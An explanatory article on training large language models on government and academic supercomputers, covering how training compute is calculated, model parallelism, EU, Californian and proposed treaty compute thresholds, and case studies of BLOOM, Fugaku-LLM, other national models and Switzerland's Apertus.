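# Large language model training runs on government and academic supercomputers

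## Public supercomputers and how training compute is measured

A public supercomputer is a large computer that a government, a university or a public research body owns or mainly pays for. Examples include Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory outside Chicago. These machines mostly run simulations of climate, combustion, and the behaviour of materials and molecules. In recent years, some have also trained large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. An early example is BLOOM, which was trained on a French national supercomputer in 2022.

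Scientists apply for time on a public supercomputer, and the facility grants each successful project an allocation, a fixed amount of machine time usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU is an accelerator chip that does many simple calculations at once, and a GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. Dozens of unrelated projects may run on the same day, sharing the network and storage. Scheduling software picks which job starts next and stops any job that reaches its time limit, commonly between a few hours and two days.

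An AI company can give most of its cluster to a single job for as long as the job takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months. A scientific user whose jobs are limited to 24 hours can still train a model for months by saving the half-finished model to disk and queuing again, but the waiting makes training take longer, and every save uses storage shared with other people.

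Physics simulation and language model training also place different demands on chips. Most physics simulation uses 64-bit numbers (FP64), because small rounding errors add up over millions of time steps. Language model training can use much less precise numbers, and most developers use the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16. Erben and colleagues note that halving a number's length generally doubles the operations a chip can do per second, and specialised circuits can widen the gap. Nvidia rates its H100, a standard AI chip of 2022, at about 67 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 989 trillion in BF16, a ratio of nearly 15. AMD designed its chips in Frontier with simulation in mind, and their ratio is about four. The Top500 list, the usual ranking of supercomputers, is based on their speed on an FP64 problem, so a machine's rank is a poor guide to how fast it could train a language model.

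Several governments and research groups want limits or duties on large training runs, and a limit has to cover every place where such a run could happen, including a supercomputer bought for climate science if it has enough suitable chips. The strictest detailed proposal so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. It would forbid any concentration of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Almost every modern national supercomputer with GPUs far exceeds the 16-H100 limit, so inspectors would need to know what these machines can do and what they are doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed reports in November that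 the European Union was renewing its push for a global AI pact, along with an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify what AI companies declare about their compute use.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the formats just described. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a measure of speed, and confusing it with total FLOP is a common source of errors about supercomputers. A machine running at one exaflop per second does 10^18 FLOP every second, or 8.6 × 10^22 in a day.

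One method starts from the model. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. That costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then comes a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much. Two plus four makes six:

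training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The word "active" matters only for some models. The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in a long passage, but this computation is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found a gap of about 6% between the short formula (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) and a detailed count (4.06 × 10^25 FLOP).

The other method starts from the machine:

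training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It never gets near 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

A hypothetical model has 10 billion parameters, all active, and is trained on 2 trillion tokens. The first method gives 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. According to the machine's logs, the run used 1,000 chips for 3.5 days (302,400 seconds), each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. The second method gives 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 302,400 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The two results agree because the example's numbers were chosen to match. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but had to guess the utilisation could get anything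 from 6 × 10^22 FLOP (at 20%) to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP (at 60%), a range that includes 10^23, one of the legal thresholds described below.

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree within a factor of two for real models when some inputs are guessed. The European Commission accepts either method in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and asks developers for an estimate accurate to within 30%. One of its worked examples converts GPU-hours, the unit public facilities allocate, to FLOP. An unnamed language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. At 3,600 seconds an hour, 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

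Two details of the machine-based method can cause errors. First, the peak figure has to be the one for the number format the run used. Using an H100's FP64 rating for a BF16 run would give an estimate fifteen times too small. Once the operations are counted, the format has no legal significance, because the Commission counts all operations equally. Second, a chip short of memory may discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The Commission does not require developers to count the recalculation, and a utilisation figure that includes it will raise the estimate.

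Erben and colleagues prefer the machine-based method for regulators, mostly because companies keep a model's design and the size of its training data secret, while outsiders can at least roughly check chip counts and dates. Academic teams tend to publish both sets of numbers, so training compute is easier to estimate for runs on public machines.

### Why parameter counts mislead

News reports usually give a model's size in parameters, but size alone is a poor guide to training compute, which depends just as much on the number of training tokens. The Commission's guidelines list one model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and another with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The second model needed about 70% more compute, although it is less than a sixth of the size.

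Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. The formula should include only the parameters that a token passes through, which are called the active parameters.

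*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained on Aurora, a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion. The larger model sent each token to 8 of its 64 experts, so only 1.3 billion of its parameters were active. Both models trained on the same 4 trillion tokens, and the formula, which counts only active parameters, gives about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP for each. Using the larger model's total parameter count would give 1.7 × 10^23, about five times too much, and would place it above the EU's lowest threshold when it belongs well below. Total size also affects what a model can do and, as the next part explains, how much memory it needs. The larger model averaged 67.0% on a set of standard tests, compared with 60.3% for the dense one.

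The same team also trained a model with 220 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, but stopped after 100 billion tokens. That comes to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

### Splitting a model over many chips

During training a chip has to hold much more than the model itself. Vooturi and colleagues itemise the usual minimum as 16 bytes per parameter:

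- 2 bytes for the parameter in 16-bit form
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the correction that the backward pass computes
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the optimiser, the procedure that applies the corrections, keeps for each parameter

A model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes of memory, and each of Aurora's GPU units has 64. For a mixture-of-experts model, this calculation should use the total parameter count, since every expert takes up memory whether or not a given token uses it.

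The number of bytes needed per parameter depends on the software, and published figures differ. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 bytes per parameter in a table but elsewhere gives 24 terabytes for a trillion parameters, which is 24 bytes each. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood checked the arithmetic in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier* and could not account for the other ten. Using a range of 16 to 24 bytes, Lockwood estimates that a single copy of a trillion-parameter model would fill at least 256 to 384 of Frontier's GPUs. Intermediate results need additional memory.

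So engineers have to cut the job up, and they have three main ways to do it.

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. The copies pool their gradients after every step to stay identical. A variant called sharded data parallelism saves memory by storing only a slice of the model on each chip and fetching the other slices layer by layer when needed, but this increases network traffic.

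Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. A layer is mostly a few very large tables of numbers, and each chip takes a strip of each table and computes part of the answer. The chips then have to combine their parts before the next layer can start, which happens many times for every batch of text. Only the links inside a node, one server holding several accelerators, are fast enough for this. Lockwood notes that throughput on Frontier fell by half as soon as the strips spread beyond those links, and Dash and colleagues advise keeping tensor parallelism within a single node.

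Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive whole layers. With twelve layers on four chips, the first chip holds layers one to three and passes its results to the second, and so on. This requires little communication between chips. But the later chips are idle at the start of each batch and the earlier ones at the end, a gap called the pipeline bubble. In the simplest schedule, with p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the bubble is about (p − 1)/m of the working time, so with eight stages and 32 pieces it is about 22%. Cutting the batch into more pieces shrinks the bubble.

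Large runs combine all three methods, and mixture-of-experts models can also put different experts on different chips. The right mix depends on the machine's network as much as on its chips. Because a run with thousands of fast accelerators can still train slowly, utilisation has to be measured, and teams on public machines have put a lot of work into speed tests.

### The thresholds: 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP

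Four round numbers, spaced a factor of ten apart, serve as reference points for the size of a training run. Each comes from a law or a proposal.

The European Commission uses **10^23 FLOP** of training compute as its working test for a "general-purpose AI model" under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than this and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text, though the Commission can make exceptions in both directions. Since 2 August 2025, developers of such models have had documentation and copyright duties, with some relief for open-source releases. The guidelines that set the threshold are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold, but raised it after deciding that several small models among its examples, which academic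 groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent what the law is aimed at.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above **10^24 FLOP** and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The 10^24 ceiling has no legal force anywhere. They set it low because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of compute can achieve. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would already have been illegal under the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. No government has taken up either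 proposal.

The AI Act itself sets the threshold of **10^25 FLOP**. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The count here is broader, including later fine-tuning and, with some exceptions, the compute used to generate artificial training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the fines at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It is doubtful whether the threshold will last. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted it updated because tens of models were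 about to pass it, and that the Commission had made no commitment.

California's SB 53, now in effect, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at **10^26 operations**. According to the National Law Review, the count includes later fine-tuning, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The state must review these definitions every year. New York and Illinois have followed with laws that *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, calls very similar in scope. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could override these state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such plan, from June.

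The table converts the marks into machine time, using the chips from the invented example, which have a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and run at 40% utilisation. This is close to what an H100 might achieve under good conditions.

| Training compute | GPU-hours | On 1,000 chips | On 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 690,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 9.5 months | 29 days |
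| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 7.9 years | 9.5 months |

A run on a public machine can pass one of these thresholds without any law applying to it. The duties fall on whoever develops or supplies the model, and hosting the run does not by itself give the computer's owner any. The Commission gives the example of a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which falls outside the rules because it only models weather. The AI Act's definition also excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, although Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model can fall under the Act without ever being released to the public. California's statute excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, which may matter for national laboratories. A treaty of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would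 be much stricter, because its controls would start with the chips.

### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence about language models on public supercomputers comes from five kinds of record, which support very different claims. A finished run, in which a team trains on all its planned data and produces a usable model, is the strongest evidence because it proves that the machine, software and allocation were enough for at least that much compute. A speed test runs a model briefly to measure how fast the machine could train it, and leaves no trained model behind. The trillion-parameter test on Frontier was a speed test, although many headlines reported it as a finished run. An announced project is evidence of what was planned. Allocation records show how much time a facility gave a project, which is often the tightest limit, but a grant of GPU-hours does not prove that the project produced a model.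 Hardware counts, multiplied by peak chip speed, give the most compute a machine could deliver if it ran nothing else for months.

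## Finished models: BLOOM, Fugaku-LLM and other national projects

In July 2022, an international group of researchers finished training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on a supercomputer owned by the French state. Two years later, a Japanese team released Fugaku-LLM, a much smaller model that it had trained on a machine without GPUs. Both teams published their parameter and token counts, so readers can work out the training compute. The BLOOM team also published its GPU-hours, so readers can also check how much of the chips' speed went into useful work.

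### BLOOM on Jean Zay

BigScience, an open collaboration with no computer of its own, developed BLOOM. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) write in *BLOOM* that the project began when GENCI, which provides supercomputers for French public research, granted it time on Jean Zay. Jean Zay is at IDRIS, a computing centre outside Paris run by CNRS, the national research organisation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, started the work with language researchers in France. More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds contributed directly to the model, the data or the tests. Before BigScience, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China.

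The grant covered little beyond computing time, and the best-known run on a public machine also depended on a good deal of private labour. Hugging Face says in *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* that it assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the project and paid for all the infrastructure beyond Jean Zay's compute. BigScience trained the model with Megatron-DeepSpeed, which combines software packages from Nvidia and Microsoft, and engineers from both companies helped make it work.

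The grant gave BigScience 18 weeks' dedicated use of 52 nodes, each with eight A100s, the Nvidia AI chip that preceded the H100, according to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). BigScience kept four nodes in reserve, which left 384 chips for training, or 1,161,216 GPU-hours over the 18 weeks.

The size of the model followed from this budget. The planners assumed that each chip would do 100 trillion useful operations per second. They multiplied that by the hours available and subtracted a margin for breakdowns, which left about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the scaling laws they had fitted, which predict how a model's performance depends on its size and training data, the best model for that much compute had 392 billion parameters and trained on only 165 billion tokens. But BLOOM was supposed to handle 46 human languages and 13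 programming languages, and the planners wanted 300 to 400 billion tokens so that the rarer languages would get enough text. With the compute fixed, training on more tokens meant using fewer parameters, between 160 and 200 billion. The planners timed 20 possible designs on the hardware and picked a fast one with 176 billion parameters.

While BLOOM was training, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their revised scaling laws suggested 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens for BLOOM's compute budget. BigScience could hardly have followed this advice even if it had known earlier, because its whole dataset came to 341 billion tokens and good text was scarce in many of its languages. It instead added 25 billion tokens of repeated data, bringing the total to 366 billion.

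The formula from the previous section gives BLOOM's training compute:

6 × 176.2 × 10^9 parameters × 366 × 10^9 tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

This is within 1% of the plan, well above the EU's 10^23 mark, and less than half of the 10^24 ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The run was also large for its time. The planning paper by Le Scao and colleagues lists the compute used for seven earlier models with more than 100 billion parameters, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA. BLOOM used about 23% more than GPT-3, and only one of these models, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, used more than BLOOM.

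### What broke

The worst failure came before the main run, when BigScience spent several months trying and failing to train a 104-billion-parameter model on V100s, an older Nvidia chip. These runs used FP16, a 16-bit format that cannot hold numbers much above 65,000. When an intermediate result exceeds that limit, the calculation overflows and the model's errors start to grow instead of shrinking. BF16, the other common 16-bit format, covers the same range as a 32-bit number but with less precision. BigScience switched to BF16 when it got A100s, which support the format, and the instability went away.

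The new chips arrived at the last moment, and the time allocation had an end date. Hugging Face describes the two months before the start as the hardest part of the project. An engineer had to write the BF16 version of the optimiser in a hurry. Other faults appeared only when the job ran on all 48 nodes. The software hung, so the team had to change how it launched work on the GPUs and split some of the data into smaller groups.

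Training began in early March 2022 and ran fairly smoothly. One or two GPUs failed each week, and a spare node replaced the broken one. The team saved the model's state, a 2.3-terabyte file, every three hours, so a crash lost an hour and a half of work on average. Full disks and a bug in the software that loads the training text caused several longer stops of five to ten hours.

Jean Zay's scheduling software lets only the person who started a job control it, a nuisance peculiar to shared scientific machines. The BigScience team was spread from Europe to western Canada, so its engineers built a workaround that let any of them stop the run.

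In August, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) prepared course slides on these problems for experienced supercomputer users who may never have trained a language model at scale. The slides cover failures, shared file systems, saving the model's state and automatic restarts, all drawn from training runs on Argonne's own machines.

### Why 50% of peak speed became 32%

BLOOM's developers reported that each A100 reached 156 trillion operations per second in their fastest configuration, which is 50% of the chip's BF16 peak of 312 trillion. The totals for the whole run give a much lower utilisation. Le Scao and colleagues put the machine time at 1,082,990 GPU-hours, or 3.9 × 10^9 GPU-seconds. Dividing the total of 3.87 × 10^23 FLOP by that time gives 99 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, or 32% of the peak.

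Most of the gap arises because the two figures count different operations. BLOOM's GPUs saved memory by recalculating many intermediate results, so in effect the forward pass ran twice. The chips therefore did about eight operations per parameter for each token (2 + 2 + 4), compared with six in the standard formula. In the planning paper, the first count is "hardware FLOP" and the second is "model FLOP". The reported speed of 156 trillion operations per second is based on hardware FLOP.

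In the team's benchmarks, the chosen design ran at 150 trillion hardware operations per second per chip and took 105 seconds per training step. A full step in the final run processed 2,048 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 4.2 million tokens, which takes 4.4 × 10^18 useful operations. If the benchmark used the same batch and the same 384 chips, each chip did about 110 trillion useful operations per second, or 35% of its peak. The ratio of 150 to 110 is close to eight to six, the ratio expected from recomputation, so recomputation explains nearly all of this part of the gap.

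Lost time accounts for the rest. At 4.2 million tokens per step, 366 billion tokens take about 87,000 steps, or 106 days at 105 seconds per step. The recorded GPU-hours amount to 117 days on 384 chips. (The run is usually described as three and a half months long, but it was slightly longer, beginning in early March and ending in July.) About a tenth of the machine time was therefore not spent training at full speed. One or two GPUs failed each week, and each failure lost about an hour and a half, which adds up to only one or two days. The longer outages may have taken another day or two. The planners had also expected to lose time at the beginning, when the run used smaller batches.

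An outsider who estimated training compute from the GPU-hours and the reported 50% would get 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 57% too high and outside the European Commission's 30% margin.

### Fugaku-LLM: a run without GPUs

Fugaku, at the RIKEN research institute in Kobe, was the fastest supercomputer in the world when it opened in 2020. It has 158,976 nodes, each with one A64FX, a general-purpose processor (CPU) that Fujitsu designed for scientific computing. In 2023 companies everywhere were buying up GPUs and Japan had very few, but it already had Fugaku.

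Tokyo Institute of Technology, Tohoku University, Fujitsu and RIKEN began working on training language models on Fugaku in May 2023. Nagoya University and the companies CyberAgent and Kotoba Technologies joined in August. The project used machine time set aside for government policy goals, so it did not go through the ordinary competition among scientists. Its official aim was to develop and share training methods for Fugaku, and the team promised to publish any model that resulted from the tests.

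Fugaku-LLM came out in May 2024. Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) reports that the model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 13,824 nodes with 380 billion tokens, about 60% of them Japanese. The Japanese version of the announcement, Tokyo Tech's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」で学習した大規模言語モデル「Fugaku-LLM」を公開* (2024), rounds the token count to about 400 billion. With either token count, the training compute is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thirteenth of BLOOM's. That is below the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold, but Scher and colleagues' treaty would still have required approval and monitoring for the run.

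Training such a small model took nearly 14,000 processors because each one is much slower than an H100. *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」政策対応枠における大規模言語モデル分散並列学習手法の開発について* (2023), a set of progress slides published by MEXT, the Japanese science ministry, lists the A64FX's peak as 6.76 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers and 13.5 trillion with 16-bit numbers. An H100 reaches 989 trillion in BF16. Going by the 32-bit figure, which the project team used for its own planning, the 13,824 nodes together had about the peak speed of 95 H100s.

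Italy's Leonardo supercomputer has 13,824 A100 GPUs. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) puts their combined BF16 peak at 4,313 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The 13,824 Fugaku nodes have a combined peak of 93 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 46 times less despite the equal chip count.

### What the team had to rewrite

The usual training software is written for GPUs, and almost none of it ran well on Fugaku. As the team's first step, Kotoba Technologies ported Megatron-DeepSpeed, the package BigScience had used, to Fugaku's A64FX processors.

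Most of the time spent training a language model goes to multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia supplies finely tuned code for this on its own chips, but Fugaku had nothing comparable for the table sizes that occur in language models. The team next wrote a faster multiplication library and reports that it sped up the operation sixfold compared with an earlier implementation.

The other major task was speeding up communication between nodes. Fugaku's network, Tofu, connects each node to its neighbours in a six-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. The network is fast, but its layout suits some traffic patterns better than others. The team rewrote the routines that pool gradients to fit this layout, which made communication three times faster.

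The team also had to limit the number of copies of the model. Plain data parallelism would have put a full copy on each of the 13,824 nodes. Each copy needs its own share of every batch, so the batches would have been too large for efficient learning. A full copy also would not have fit on one node, because a 13-billion-parameter model needs 208 gigabytes during training, at 16 bytes per parameter, and a Fugaku node has 32. So the team split each copy across many nodes with tensor and pipeline parallelism.

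The software reached 10% of the processors' theoretical peak in May 2023 and 25% by September, with a target of 50%. Neither announcement gives the length of the final run, so it can't be checked the way BLOOM's can. If the run held 25% of the 32-bit peak throughout, it took about 15 days, compared with 37 at the original 10%.

The team did not expect to compete with the largest companies. In its slides, it estimated how long all of Fugaku would need to train OpenAI's models, first at theoretical peak speed and then at a more realistic quarter of that. At the lower speed, GPT-3 would take about 13 days, and GPT-4, whose training compute the team guessed at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would take more than three and a half years. At the end of the slides, the team compared Fugaku's processor with newer GPUs and remarked that the gap in 16-bit speed carries over directly into real training. The team hoped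 the project would provide experience for designing Fugaku's successor.

Fugaku-LLM performed respectably for its size. Tokyo Tech reports that it averaged 5.5 out of 10 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench, a common test of chatbot answers. This was the best result at the time for an open model trained in Japan on original data.

### Training from scratch and continued training

Many national models are built from someone else's. In continued training, a team takes a finished open model, usually from a company, and trains it further on text in the team's own language. Swallow, a Japanese family of models, was made this way. In *大規模言語モデルの分散並列学習*, Fujii and Yokota describe how they continued training Meta's Llama 2 on Japanese text at three sizes, up to 70 billion parameters.

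Training from scratch and continued training look alike in a list of models but differ greatly in compute. Suppose a team trains the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on another 100 billion tokens. The formula gives 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, not much more than Fugaku-LLM took. Meta had already trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, which took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the same formula. Attributing all of the finished model's training to the public machine would overstate the machine's share by a factor of about 21. The table below therefore includes only models trained from scratch.

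Publicly funded models are not always trained on public machines. In October 2023 Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) announced LLM-jp-13B, the first model from a large collaboration of universities and companies. NII says the run used 96 A100s on mdx, a computing platform shared by Japanese universities. The project's next big model, with 172 billion parameters, was too large for mdx. According to NVIDIA, the team trained it on H100s rented from Google Cloud and planned to use 2.1 trillion tokens. That would take about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the compute used for BLOOM, but the run does not count toward public supercomputer totals because it used a commercial cloud.

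LLM-jp-13B's compute can only be estimated from its chips and the time on mdx, which the Fugaku slides list as 60 days for the collaboration. Ninety-six A100s running for that long at BLOOM's utilisation would perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and at 60% of peak they would still perform less than 10^23.

Researchers in Finland trained a family of Finnish models on LUMI, a European machine with AMD chips. Their paper, *FinGPT* (2023), reports that the largest jobs used 192 nodes. It counts these as 1,536 GPUs, although they contain only 768 GPU packages, because each package holds two chips that software treats as separate GPUs. A GPU-hour on LUMI can therefore mean an hour on one chip or on a whole package, and comparisons with other machines need to account for which is meant. The paper also notes that the researchers adapted BLOOM's training code.

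The table adds two smaller BigScience models, France's Lucie 7B, the two Mula models that Vooturi and colleagues trained on Aurora, and Switzerland's Apertus. Lucie's token count comes from *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026). The list is a selection. Other teams have trained models from scratch on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona (EuroLLM and Salamandra) and on Leonardo (Minerva).

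| Model | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Year released or published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2022 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | Jean Zay | 7.1 billion | 341 billion | 1.4 × 10^22 | 2022 |
| BigScience test model | Jean Zay | 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 2022 |
| LLM-jp-13B | mdx, Japan | 13 billion | – | below 10^23, from chip time | 2023 |
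| Fugaku-LLM | Fugaku, Japan | 13 billion | 380 billion | 3.0 × 10^22 | 2024 |
| Lucie 7B | Jean Zay | 7 billion | 2.3 trillion | 9.7 × 10^22 | 2025 |
| Apertus | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 6 × 10^24 | 2025 |
| Mula, dense | Aurora, United States | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 2026 |
| Mula, mixture-of-experts | Aurora | 6.9 billion (1.3 billion active) | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 2026 |

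Apart from Apertus, none of the later models in the table took as much compute as BLOOM. Teams shifted towards using more training text relative to model size. BLOOM had about two training tokens for each parameter, Fugaku-LLM had 29, and Lucie had more than 300. A small model trained on a lot of text takes less compute to run afterwards, and it needs fewer chips to hold it during training, which suits a team with a modest share of a public machine.

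### What had to come together

A finished model reflects the people and software behind it as much as the hardware, and several of these projects had people in common. Rio Yokota of Tokyo Tech led the Fugaku project, worked on Swallow and helped set up the computers for LLM-jp. Shota Sasaki of CyberAgent was on the Fugaku team and was one of the two people who trained LLM-jp's first model. Conglong Li is credited as an engineer on both BLOOM and LLM-jp. BLOOM, *FinGPT*, Fugaku-LLM and the first LLM-jp model all used versions of Megatron-DeepSpeed.

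A hardware count leaves out much of the work of training a model. In its contributor list, *LLM-jp* (2024) credits one professor, Kenjiro Taura, with finding out why mdx was losing data packets as its GPUs exchanged them. Until someone fixes a fault like that, a cluster with enough chips may still be unable to train a large model at a useful speed. A finished run shows that a team overcame all such obstacles at least once, on that machine, with the data and time it had.

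The compute used to train each finished model is a lower bound on its machine's capacity, and probably a very loose one, because each run used only a small part of the machine. BLOOM ran on the newest part of Jean Zay, which, according to GENCI, had just over 400 of the machine's more than 3,100 GPUs. Fugaku-LLM used 8.7% of Fugaku's nodes. The largest *FinGPT* jobs used about 6% of the nodes in LUMI's GPU section.

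Training compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, so increasing both 11.5-fold takes about 132 times the compute. The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) does not account for this in its estimate that the whole of Fugaku could perhaps train 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. The estimate multiplies parameters, tokens and nodes each by about 11.5, starting from a run that used 8.7% of the machine to train 13 billion parameters on 380 billion tokens. With 11.5 times the nodes and no loss of efficiency, the larger run would take 11.5 times as long as the original. In the same time as the original run, the whole of Fugaku could have trained a model that required about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than BLOOM.

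There is some evidence that Fugaku can sustain high speeds on far more nodes. In *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025) simulated burning rocket fuel on 73,728 nodes, using neural networks to speed up the chemistry. With a mix of 16-bit and other number formats, the simulation reached 316.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 32% of peak. A day at that speed is 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly as much as Fugaku-LLM's entire training run. However, the simulation only applied neural networks that were already trained, so it did not have to pool gradients after every step, and a language model might not train as fast.

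Newer public machines have much higher theoretical peak performance than those used for the early runs. Raffi and colleagues report a BF16 peak of 23,300 × 10^15 FLOP/s for JUPITER, in Germany, which is 194 times that of the 384 A100s that trained BLOOM. At the same 32% utilisation, JUPITER could repeat the BLOOM run in under 15 hours, but it is uncertain whether it could sustain that utilisation. Raffi and colleagues imitated the network traffic of AI training on several European machines, with up to 2,400 GPUs, and found that measurements of a job running alone can be misleading because other users' jobs compete for the network.

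Companies passed BLOOM's scale long ago. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 100 times as much compute as BLOOM and nearly 1,300 times as much as Fugaku-LLM. DeepSeek-R1 took ten times as much as BLOOM. Among the public runs in the table, only Apertus reaches DeepSeek-R1's range, at about 16 times BLOOM's compute, which is still below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

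## Apertus: a 70-billion-parameter model trained on Switzerland's Alps

Apertus is a family of open language models that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, its training data and its test results. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), written by the engineers who ran the machine, describes what broke during the run and how they repaired it.

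### A machine divided by software

CSCS runs Alps for several groups at once, including weather and climate forecasters and scientists running ordinary simulations. The machine contains several types of chip, but its main part consists of 10,752 Nvidia GH200s in 2,688 nodes of four. A GH200 combines an H100-generation GPU and a CPU in one package. Its peak BF16 speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s, the same as the H100's.

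CSCS divides Alps into virtual clusters and sets up each one separately, whereas a supercomputer traditionally gives all its users the same system software. Each node has a label that assigns it to a cluster. Management software starts the node with a minimal operating system and then adds the services that the cluster's users need, such as a job scheduler. To reassign a node from weather forecasting to AI, an administrator changes its label and triggers a reconfiguration.

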